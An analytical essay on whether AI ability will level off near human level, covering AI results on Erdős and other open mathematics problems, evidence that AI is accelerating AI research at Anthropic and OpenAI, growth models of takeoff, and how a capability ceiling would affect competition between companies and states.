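Mathematics took much less time than chess. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved. But mathematicians had written these problems and knew the answers, so a perfect score can't show that AI has gone beyond people, which is also true of the ARC tests.

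Open problems are a better test of that if someone fixes the list in advance. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it had instead found existing solutions in the literature, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of Erdős problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation." Even genuine successes are little evidence of how often AI succeeds if nobody publishes the failures.

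*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) dealt with both difficulties. Of 652 open problems, Bloom chose those he thought hardest and most interesting, which gave 68 conjectures. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

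Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. One of them, which Erdős had posed by 1931, is about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the largest number in the second is smaller. The first set can be extended by repeated doubling. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any set with this property is at least some fixed fraction of the largest number in the doubling set of the same size. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be made as small as desired if the sets are large enough.

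Those five solutions took more than $220,000 of computation in all. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts, once for only $47, but 172 attempts at 56 others produced nothing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by late October, by AI or by people. The rise from 5 to 17 shows that Astra's first results were not a limit for AI, but it doesn't measure the progress of any one system, because OpenAI had solved many of them with an unreleased model.

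An AI system can solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades without having greater insight than they do. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. A machine that can try many methods on many problems will find more of these changes, so the number of attempts may explain some of the success. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and in October published 372 groups of results, some of which are only partial progress. If each group corresponds to one problem, about 9% of the problems led to published results.

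### What outsiders have checked

The most thoroughly checked result is from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche* reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), later translating the 18-page proof into Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the translation had to derive a deep result that the original could cite.

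The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Levent Alpöge presented in July is much easier to check. He said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that a map made of polynomials is reversible if a certain determinant of the map is a constant other than zero. A map with such a determinant refutes the conjecture if it sends two different points to the same place, and anyone with algebra software can confirm both properties.

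OpenAI announced ten more results from Astra in August, none of which had been peer reviewed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that the results had Lean proofs, and that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable also proved one of the ten once people knew which question to ask. Astra's short-lived lead on that problem therefore came partly from the choice of what to attempt.

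In September OpenAI announced that its 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems, by finding that the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that a Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not match the written paper, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) says Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution. The Week's *Proof* reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge dispute the credit, saying that the proof uses their unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. If Buckmaster and Alpöge are right, the result is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

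Outside checks of the claims OpenAI made on 26 October are less advanced:

- OpenAI says it has disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a central type of logic problem. The proof and a Lean version are public. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* names Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who first proposed the hypothesis, as leaders of the group studying it. In December, Eurasia Review still described this result, and a similar one from Anthropic, as claims.
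- Experts can also examine the proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space a needle needs to turn in every direction. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes its machine check as partial.
- OpenAI has kept back its 1,147-page proof on Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Problem, while a committee of five physicists studies it. Nobody else can check it yet.

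In November a researcher at the start-up Physical Superintelligence used Claude Fable 5.2 to prove a conjecture about quantum computers by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. The proof passed a Lean check, and UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson considers it correct but doesn't fully understand it. The proof had not yet been peer-reviewed, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026).

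Later that month OpenAI claimed that its model had proved a limit on how fast two tables of numbers can be multiplied. For tables with *n* rows and columns, the school method takes about *n*³ operations, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. OpenAI's claim is that no method can get it below 2.25. If so, even a perfect algorithm for tables with a million rows and columns would need at least about a fifth as many operations as the 2024 record, ignoring constant factors. The Lean proof covers a narrower version of the claim, and *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) found no announcement of an independent check.

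Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that the same paper contains a theorem about the size of computer circuits that may be even more important. OpenAI had not announced this theorem, which is still unconfirmed. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Zamir doubts anyone on the team had seen its significance.

### Research without a quick check

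AI has done less well in research where results are harder to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way.

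The evidence from laboratories is older. In a randomised trial that Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted biology tasks. Of those who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference could easily be chance, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial tested whether AI helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work, so it can't show how AI compares with the best biologists.

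Neither study is good evidence of a ceiling. Both used models older than Astra, and Kirgis and colleagues had only two cases. But the contrast with mathematics is large enough to need an explanation, and a plausible one is that mathematical results are easier to check.

### Cheap checking or a human limit

When answers are quick and easy to check, developers can use the check in reinforcement learning, and users can run many attempts and keep one that passes. Suppose that 2% of attempts at a problem succeed. Out of a hundred attempts, Lean would accept the two correct ones and reject the rest. A human reviewer who wrongly approved 5% of the bad attempts would accept about five of those as well, so only 29% of the approved answers would be right. If each check were a month-long experiment, few people would make a hundred attempts.

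The benefit in training probably matters more. The Indian Express reports that nearly all of OpenAI's October results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, without the swarm that worked on Navier–Stokes. AI can also do well when only people judge the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of a project called First Proof, in which four AI systems wrote ordinary proofs for ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Human referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of the problems.

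AI systems can also learn from checks that are slow to carry out, if people have already done them. Working out a protein's shape by experiment can take months, but in 2020 AlphaFold predicted many shapes with nearly experimental accuracy. DeepMind had trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades.

Sosin's view that reasoning can't supply new facts would explain much of the same pattern. A proof requires no new facts, AlphaFold could learn from an archive of them, and a laboratory has to produce them one experiment at a time. His view fits the AI research study less well, since agents on a computer can run experiments and collect facts themselves. They lacked a quick way to find out whether experts would consider the results sound and worthwhile.

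Neither explanation requires a limit near human level. Chess, Go and the Erdős problems all had easy, reliable checks, and AI did not stall near the level of the best people in any of them. If a limit near human level were the cause, AI would have stalled despite those checks.

Choosing good questions is harder to test than solving problems, because no program can score how fruitful a question will be. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures only how well AI solves problems, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas, the smaller results a proof depends on, than to prove them. To test how well AI chooses questions, researchers could mix its questions with those of leading mathematicians, hide who proposed each one, and see which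 ones other mathematicians were still building on ten years later.

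## What a ceiling would mean for takeoff

Predictions of a fast takeoff often combine two claims, and Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* makes both. The first is that hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could do ten years of research on AI algorithms in a year or less. The second is that this research would soon produce vastly superhuman systems. If ability levels off near human level, the second claim is false, but the first could still be true because it requires only human-level AIs.

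Developers can use AI to speed up AI research in four ways. They can make each copy of a system more capable, buy more chips to run more copies, run each copy faster, or reduce the compute each copy needs so that the same chips can run more of them. A ceiling on ability would rule out the first way but leave the other three.

### Growth without better copies

Making copies cheaper is especially important because AI systems working as researchers could do it themselves, without waiting for new chips. People have already made AI of a given ability much cheaper. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

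Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles whenever developers can get the same ability from half the computation. Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, that every copy stays at human level, and that the number of chips is fixed. Suppose also that running costs fall as fast as training costs, so that the number of copies grows in proportion to *A*. A standard model of research, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, then gives

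d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *b*) × (copies)^*c*.

Since copies are proportional to *A*, the growth rate of *A* varies as *A*^(*c* − *b*).

The exponent *c* measures how well research divides among many workers. If *c* were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results, so *c* is usually lower. If *c* is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.4, each doubling of *A* lowers the growth rate a fixed team can achieve by about 24%.

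Suppose *A* rises eightfold while each copy's ability stays the same. With *c* at 0.6, having eight times as many copies multiplies the growth rate by about 3.5. Harder ideas then cut that to about 1.5 times the original rate if *b* is 0.4, so progress speeds up, or to about 0.66 times the original rate if *b* is 0.8, so progress slows down.

A takeoff could be extremely fast even if it slowed down the whole time, because the starting speed matters as much as whether progress speeds up. Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes a month. With *b* at 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and *A* rises a thousandfold in about 6 months. With *b* at 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, but *A* still rises a thousandfold in about 20 months.

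Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff at the research organisation Forethought, estimated how fast takeoff would be at the start in a 2023 report that Astral Codex Ten describes. He assumed that 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years, and that a doubling will take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time AI reaches human level. But training an AI requires far more computation than running it, so a tenth of the chips that trained the first human-level system could run 100 million copies. They would do that work in about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month.

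That calculation assumes that research can be divided perfectly among workers. The copies would outnumber the 20,000 researchers by 5,000 to 1, but with *c* at 0.6 they would make progress only about 166 times as fast. The researchers would need 200 years for a doubling this hard, so the copies would need about 1.2 years. The same number of equally able copies could therefore take Davidson's month or more than a year, depending on how well research divides.

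### Estimates of the two exponents

Nobody has good separate estimates of *b* and *c* for AI research, but their ratio is enough to show whether progress would speed up. If *A* has been growing at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case

*c*/*b* = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1. At that ratio, progress would continue at a steady rate. But the estimates of algorithmic progress they cite range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, those figures give ratios of about 0.4 and 2.1, so we can't yet tell from the data whether the ratio is above or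 below 1.

Other researchers disagree too. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson and Daniel Eth find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put the ratio above 1. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, making an explosion less likely. But *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate even when each improvement requires more work than the last, if the amount of work researchers can do grows fast enough.

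### Experiments, waiting and waste

The model assumes that research consists entirely of thinking, but testing an idea about AI usually means training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If the number of chips is fixed, a million extra researchers would have to share the same chips.

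Davidson represents this problem with a number, *ρ*, that economists use to describe how easily one input can replace another. In a simple version that gives thinking and experiments equal weight,

research output = (½ × thinking^*ρ* + ½ × experiments^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

When *ρ* is 1, enough thinking can make up for any lack of experiments, but when *ρ* is negative, the scarcer input limits output. Davidson uses −0.5, which he considers typical of similar cases in economics. At that value, a hundredfold increase in thinking multiplies output by only 3.3, and no increase can multiply it by more than 4. This limit depends heavily on the weights: if thinking has a weight of 70%, it is about 11. Better algorithms can also reduce the resources experiments need, which raises the limit further.

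Davidson nevertheless expects a fast takeoff. His full model lets the supply of computing grow as well, and he estimates that going from human-level AI to AI that far surpasses people would take 1 to 12 months. Scott Alexander tried different settings in the model and found that he could prevent an explosion by making research very hard to divide or bottlenecks very severe. He thought both settings were unrealistic, though he said research by 100 million AIs might be a special case.

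Running copies faster avoids the difficulty of dividing work. Suppose a project has a hundred steps, each of which takes a day of thought and depends on the result of the step before. Eight times as many copies couldn't finish it sooner, but copies running eight times as fast could finish it in under two weeks. In the growth model, a developer who used every gain in efficiency to speed up the copies would in effect have a *c* of 1. An eightfold rise in *A* would then speed up progress even if *b* were 0.8.

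But faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run that takes three months. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research (cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026).

Efficiency also has limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. If these programs already use half of the chip's capacity, perfecting them can only double the speed. Similarly, if training has two parts that use equal amounts of computation and AI can improve only one, the total can't fall by more than half. Some algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again, but AI would probably exhaust the easy improvements first. That would produce a growth spurt followed by a slowdown, even if ability had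 no ceiling.

### Can numbers replace judgment?

One researcher with better judgment may achieve more than any number of average ones. In Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, the software engineer Steve Newman explains how small differences in skill compound. A programmer who plans twice as many steps as necessary and takes twice as long on each needs four times as long to finish. Large projects have many such layers, and a researcher who is just 10% better at each of five would be about 60% better overall. Even a ceiling slightly above the best people would therefore leave room for useful gains.

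Newman doesn't know whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. Brilliance adds little if progress comes from many small successes, each of which depends on the results of the last, but it adds a great deal if people routinely miss breakthroughs that the existing data would support. A low ceiling would therefore slow takeoff much more in the second case.

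He also expects diminishing returns from putting a million copies of an AI as gifted as Einstein on a single project, because many would end up doing routine work or waiting for experiments. But he thinks AI workers might be several times as productive as people even if they were no more intelligent. They don't get tired, they can share what they know, and a team that depends on one expert can copy that expert. Overall, he expects the period in which AI modestly exceeds people to last years, if not decades.

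Davidson puts more weight on the number of AIs. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he says perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers produce the biggest innovations in AI today. A company that could run thousands or millions of AIs at their level would have vastly more of the scarcest kind of labour. His argument requires AI to match those few dozen people, not just the average researcher. Deutsch and Chollet would accept that AI could do this, since neither thinks machines will remain worse than the best human minds.

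In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot quickly picks the low apples, and more robots of the same height can't reach the rest. METR tested something similar with the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues add that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

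This is good evidence that more copies of the models METR tested could not have replaced human researchers. It is weaker evidence about a future in which AI ability levels off at human level, because AI systems could then do every task that people can.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that raising a model's ability by one point on the ECI is worth as much as running about 16 to 35% more copies. By their figures, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which would be worth 2 to 4 times as many copies. A developer at a ceiling could use the same gain only to make copies cheaper, which would give it about twice as many, so it would lose at most about half of the benefit. But the estimate combines two older studies of different tasks, and it may not apply to research that depends on a rare insight.

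Evidence on AI's judgment is mixed. *6/4*, from the newsletter mtslive, describes an experiment in which Anthropic showed Claude Mythos the records of real research projects and asked what to do next. Mythos chose better than the researcher 64% of the time, but Anthropic had picked projects in which the researcher was about to make a mistake, so the result doesn't show that Mythos has better judgment overall. *6/4* also reports that models were still clearly worse than people at deciding which problems to pursue.

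### How much AI sped up research in 2026

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, notes that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. At that point Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

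Naam thinks data from OpenAI show how far AI is from doing research alone. Without human help, its models completed 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that length was no greater in July than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. Naam expects that the best of those models would succeed at the same 80% rate on METR benchmark tasks that take a person about four hours.

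The benchmark seems to overstate how independently AI can do real research. But the lack of improvement over those months is weaker evidence, because researchers give harder tasks to better models. OpenAI's researchers did come to use AI much more. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest rise, from late July, began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

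Cunningham and colleagues calculated how useful better models would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. If the ratio *c*/*b* is 1, the 4.5 index points gained from each doubling of efficiency must at least double research effort to make up for ideas getting harder to find, so each point has to add about 15% to research effort. After the index rose 16 points, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is only about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is an overestimate.

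Naam is more pessimistic, estimating that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The two estimates are closer than they look. In a METR survey, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, those gains are only about 2 to 4% per point, so the loop would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times as strong. Both estimates are averages over a period in which AI was quickly becoming more useful. In a July note published by METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team wrote that an acceleration could fizzle out for many reasons but that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid one.

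The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out in November. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

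The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the trend hadn't changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. METR saw no significant bottlenecks ahead, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

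Anthropic employees who used its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. With *c* at 0.6, a twelvefold rise in research effort should have made progress more than four times as fast, but METR's figures imply that AI made it about 1.7 times as fast. Part of the difference may be timing, since the staff were describing the newest model and METR was measuring a whole year. Otherwise, the staff overestimated their productivity, or experiments and other bottlenecks kept most of the gain from speeding up progress. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it's hard to know by how much.

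### What would change at a ceiling

METR's main result is about ability, so a ceiling would change it completely. Anthropic's index would stop rising on well-made tests once its models reached the ceiling, however fast research became. The doubled rate is therefore evidence that the models had not reached a ceiling by October 2026, at least on tasks with clear answers. At a ceiling, the 15% threshold would no longer apply, because developers couldn't gain any more points of ability.

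Other measurements could keep rising at a ceiling. Claude could lead a larger share of Anthropic's research, OpenAI's researchers could spend more on agents, and AI could work for longer without help, because none of these requires more than human-level ability. A ceiling also wouldn't change predictions of when AI will automate AI research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at a little under 50%. Only predictions of what comes next would change. The large increase in research effort that Davidson expects could still happen, but it wouldn't produce superintelligence.

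Even without a ceiling, automated research might not lead quickly to superintelligence. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a system can become good at solving problems of every kind only through slow and expensive contact with the real world, which research inside a data centre can't replace. If he is right, AI's general ability could stall for years after AI takes over its own development, and observers could easily mistake the stall for a ceiling. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability would probably keep falling in either case, so measuring it would not distinguish a temporary stall from a ceiling. A better test would be to give the stalled systems much more practice on real problems and see whether they improved.

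A ceiling would affect takeoff much less if AI ability kept rising and only its benefits levelled off. Being unable to forecast elections much better than trained people wouldn't hold back AI research. Takeoff would slow only if greater ability achieved little more in AI research itself, and the acceleration at Anthropic suggests that this had not happened by late 2026.

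## What a ceiling would mean for competition

If AI ability levels off, nobody can win a contest just by building a more intelligent system. A competitor can still win by running more copies, paying less for each one or having access that others lack. How much these advantages matter depends on whether the competitors are states, companies looking for customers, or a hostile AI and the people trying to stop it.

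### Selling the same product

Rao argues that AI models are a commodity because they learn from common knowledge. He writes that new ideas start with a few people who find them disturbing and become common knowledge, sometimes decades later. A model trained on common knowledge is reliable but much like its rivals, whereas one trained on ideas that are still new would be distinctive and fragile. Rao noticed the effect when he built a chatbot from his own old writing. Claude's general knowledge kept getting into the answers, and the bot talked at length about subjects he neither understands nor cares about, until he added filters based on the gaps in his own knowledge.

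In the standard economic account, companies that sell identical products compete on price. Suppose two AI companies can do a job equally well, each at a cost of $5, and either could serve every customer. If one charges $8, the other can take all the business by charging $7.90, and they will keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $5. If one company gets its cost down to $4, it can charge $4.99 and take the whole market. At a ceiling on ability, the company with the lowest costs would therefore win, and customers would get most of the benefit.

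In the essay that Asia Times republished, Noah Smith expects something similar among companies that use AI, because it would help lagging firms learn the leaders' unwritten skills. That would make the economy more competitive and benefit consumers, but firms might innovate less if rivals could copy them easily.

The price war depends on each company having enough computers to serve everyone. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the supply. In a shortage, sellers of even a commodity like coal can charge far more than it costs to dig. Similarly, Rao notes that gold is a commodity although most people own little or none. Identical AI models could therefore stay expensive for years, with much of the profit going to whoever owns the chips and data centres.

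### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Some of those changes were between models from the same company. Globaia, which uses the same index, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4, though its count may end at a different date.

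At 14 points a year, the record rises by about 2 points in seven weeks. This is less than the uncertainty in most models' scores, so some of the changes in first place may be measurement error. But measurement error can change which model is first only if the leaders are close together.

Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up when the closed one is no longer significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and some companies don't release their best closed models.

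Further down the field, models are much less alike. The median for models comparable to Fable 5.2 was 40 points on the Artificial Analysis index in November, 25 below Fable's own score, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Even the leaders can differ greatly on particular work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists scores on three tests:

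- On FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%.
- On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Carbon led by 53.9% to 51.4%.
- On RoboDojo, which involves controlling a simulated robot with two arms, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%.

A company that builds robots would not regard Fable and Astra as two sacks of the same potatoes.

### Prices and profits

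The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen sharply. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4. In August 2025 it charged 5 cents and 40 cents for GPT-5 nano, which scores 15 points higher than GPT-4 in Epoch AI's table. GPT-4's level of ability became at least 150 times cheaper per token in 29 months. The saving per task was smaller, because GPT-5 nano reasons before it answers and so uses many more tokens.

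The best models are still expensive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, which are lower than Fable 5.1's but four times the medians that Artificial Analysis reports. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 also cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task on the index. People who pay this much either need the extra quality or have some other reason to prefer Anthropic, so for them the models are not yet interchangeable.

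Anthropic also sells a fast mode, which generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. The model is the same, so customers pay the extra only for speed. A company could still sell speed even if every rival's model were equally able.

Revenue is harder to interpret. Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, growth had slowed and the company had returned to an operating loss. The loss was about 3% of revenue, based on figures in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

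Sellers of commodities usually make thin profits, so the loss fits Rao's argument. But a company can also lose money because it spends heavily on developing its next model, even if it makes a good profit on the current one. A better sign of commodification would be a fall in gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running the models for customers. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German article for investors, cites the bank William Blair as saying that investors worry about falling margins as model prices drop.

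### A ceiling or fast imitation

We would expect short leads and falling prices if the leading companies had reached a ceiling, but also if their rivals imitated them quickly. The two cases differ in whether the leaders are still improving. Suppose the best model scores 160 points and a follower, 8 points behind, gains 14 points a year. If the best model has reached a ceiling, the follower will catch up in about seven months and stay level. If the best model also gains 14 points a year, the follower will remain 8 points behind.

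The data look much more like the second case. The record has kept rising at about that rate. The lag of open-weight models has not shrunk either, since Epoch AI had estimated it at only three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

Some developers imitate a better model directly by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint says these probably include AI developers training on Claude's responses. That would be roughly $2 billion in nine months, though nobody knows how much of it paid for distillation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic has strengthened its safeguards against distillation. Rivals can also reach the same level without copying answers, because they read much of the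 same research, hire each other's staff and buy similar chips.

A company that believes in a ceiling should stop paying for research into better models and spend the money on cheaper computing. If AI systems are similar because companies copy each other, a better model still earns a premium until competitors catch up, and a company that became harder to copy could extend its lead. It could do this by using its best model only for its own research. It would lose the revenue from selling access to that model, but competitors couldn't distil it without seeing its answers.

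### States and the number of copies

Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 is American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If ability levelled off, China would probably catch up within a year or so, and the United States could not regain its lead by building a more intelligent model. The two countries would still differ in how many copies of a model they could run and in what those copies were connected to, such as factories, laboratories and weapons.

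Suppose that one state can run four times as many copies as another. Copies duplicate some of each other's work, so if output grows as the number of copies to the power 0.6, as in the last section's examples, the larger state produces

4^0.6 ≈ 2.3 times as much.

If output grew with the number of copies raised to the power of 0.6, a competitor would need about 3.2 times as many copies as its rival to produce twice as much. That exponent is only an illustration, and the actual value depends on the work. Searching satellite images is easy to divide, so four times as many copies could search nearly four times as many images. Extra copies may add almost nothing to a decision about whether to sign a treaty.

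A ceiling could therefore spread power or concentrate it. With a modest data centre, a small country that now has few engineers or advisers would have AI ones as able as any superpower's. But it could never overtake the superpower by inventing a more able system, which a small team with a new idea can do while ability is still rising. For work that requires huge numbers of copies, whoever owned the most computing power would stay ahead for as long as they could keep others from buying or building as much. Export restrictions on advanced chips would then matter more than they do now, and controls on the models would matter less.

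Even a leading developer doesn't own most of the computing power it needs. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, Observer reports. Its suppliers include Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and SpaceX, according to Mint. Several of them develop their own models. If all models became equally able, Anthropic would have less bargaining power, because its suppliers could offer customers the same intelligence directly. But developers would no longer need their largest training runs, which would free chips to run more copies and could ease the shortage of computing power.

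Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Deutsch and Chollet, gives another reason to care about numbers in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has found that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, though Britain became more powerful because it had many people like him. By analogy, a state might gain more from putting good AI into every workplace than from having the single best model.

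The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than it seems. Rich countries have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores, so wealth may explain much of the correlation. Still, Patel's basic point requires only that many of the benefits of an able person's work go to other people, as they clearly do with inventions. That can be true even if high scores aren't the main cause of wealth.

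### Small advantages in long contests

Two systems can be close enough for most customers to ignore the difference and still be unequal in a contest. Suppose that one side wins each encounter with probability 52%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 14 Elo points. The chance that it wins the majority depends on how many encounters there are:

| Independent encounters | Chance of winning the majority |
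|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 101 | 66% |
| 1,001 | 90% |
| 10,001 | more than 99.9% |

This is because luck tends to cancel out. In 1,001 encounters, the better side wins about 521 on average, and chance typically shifts that total by about 16. The better side loses the majority only if it wins at least 20 fewer than expected.

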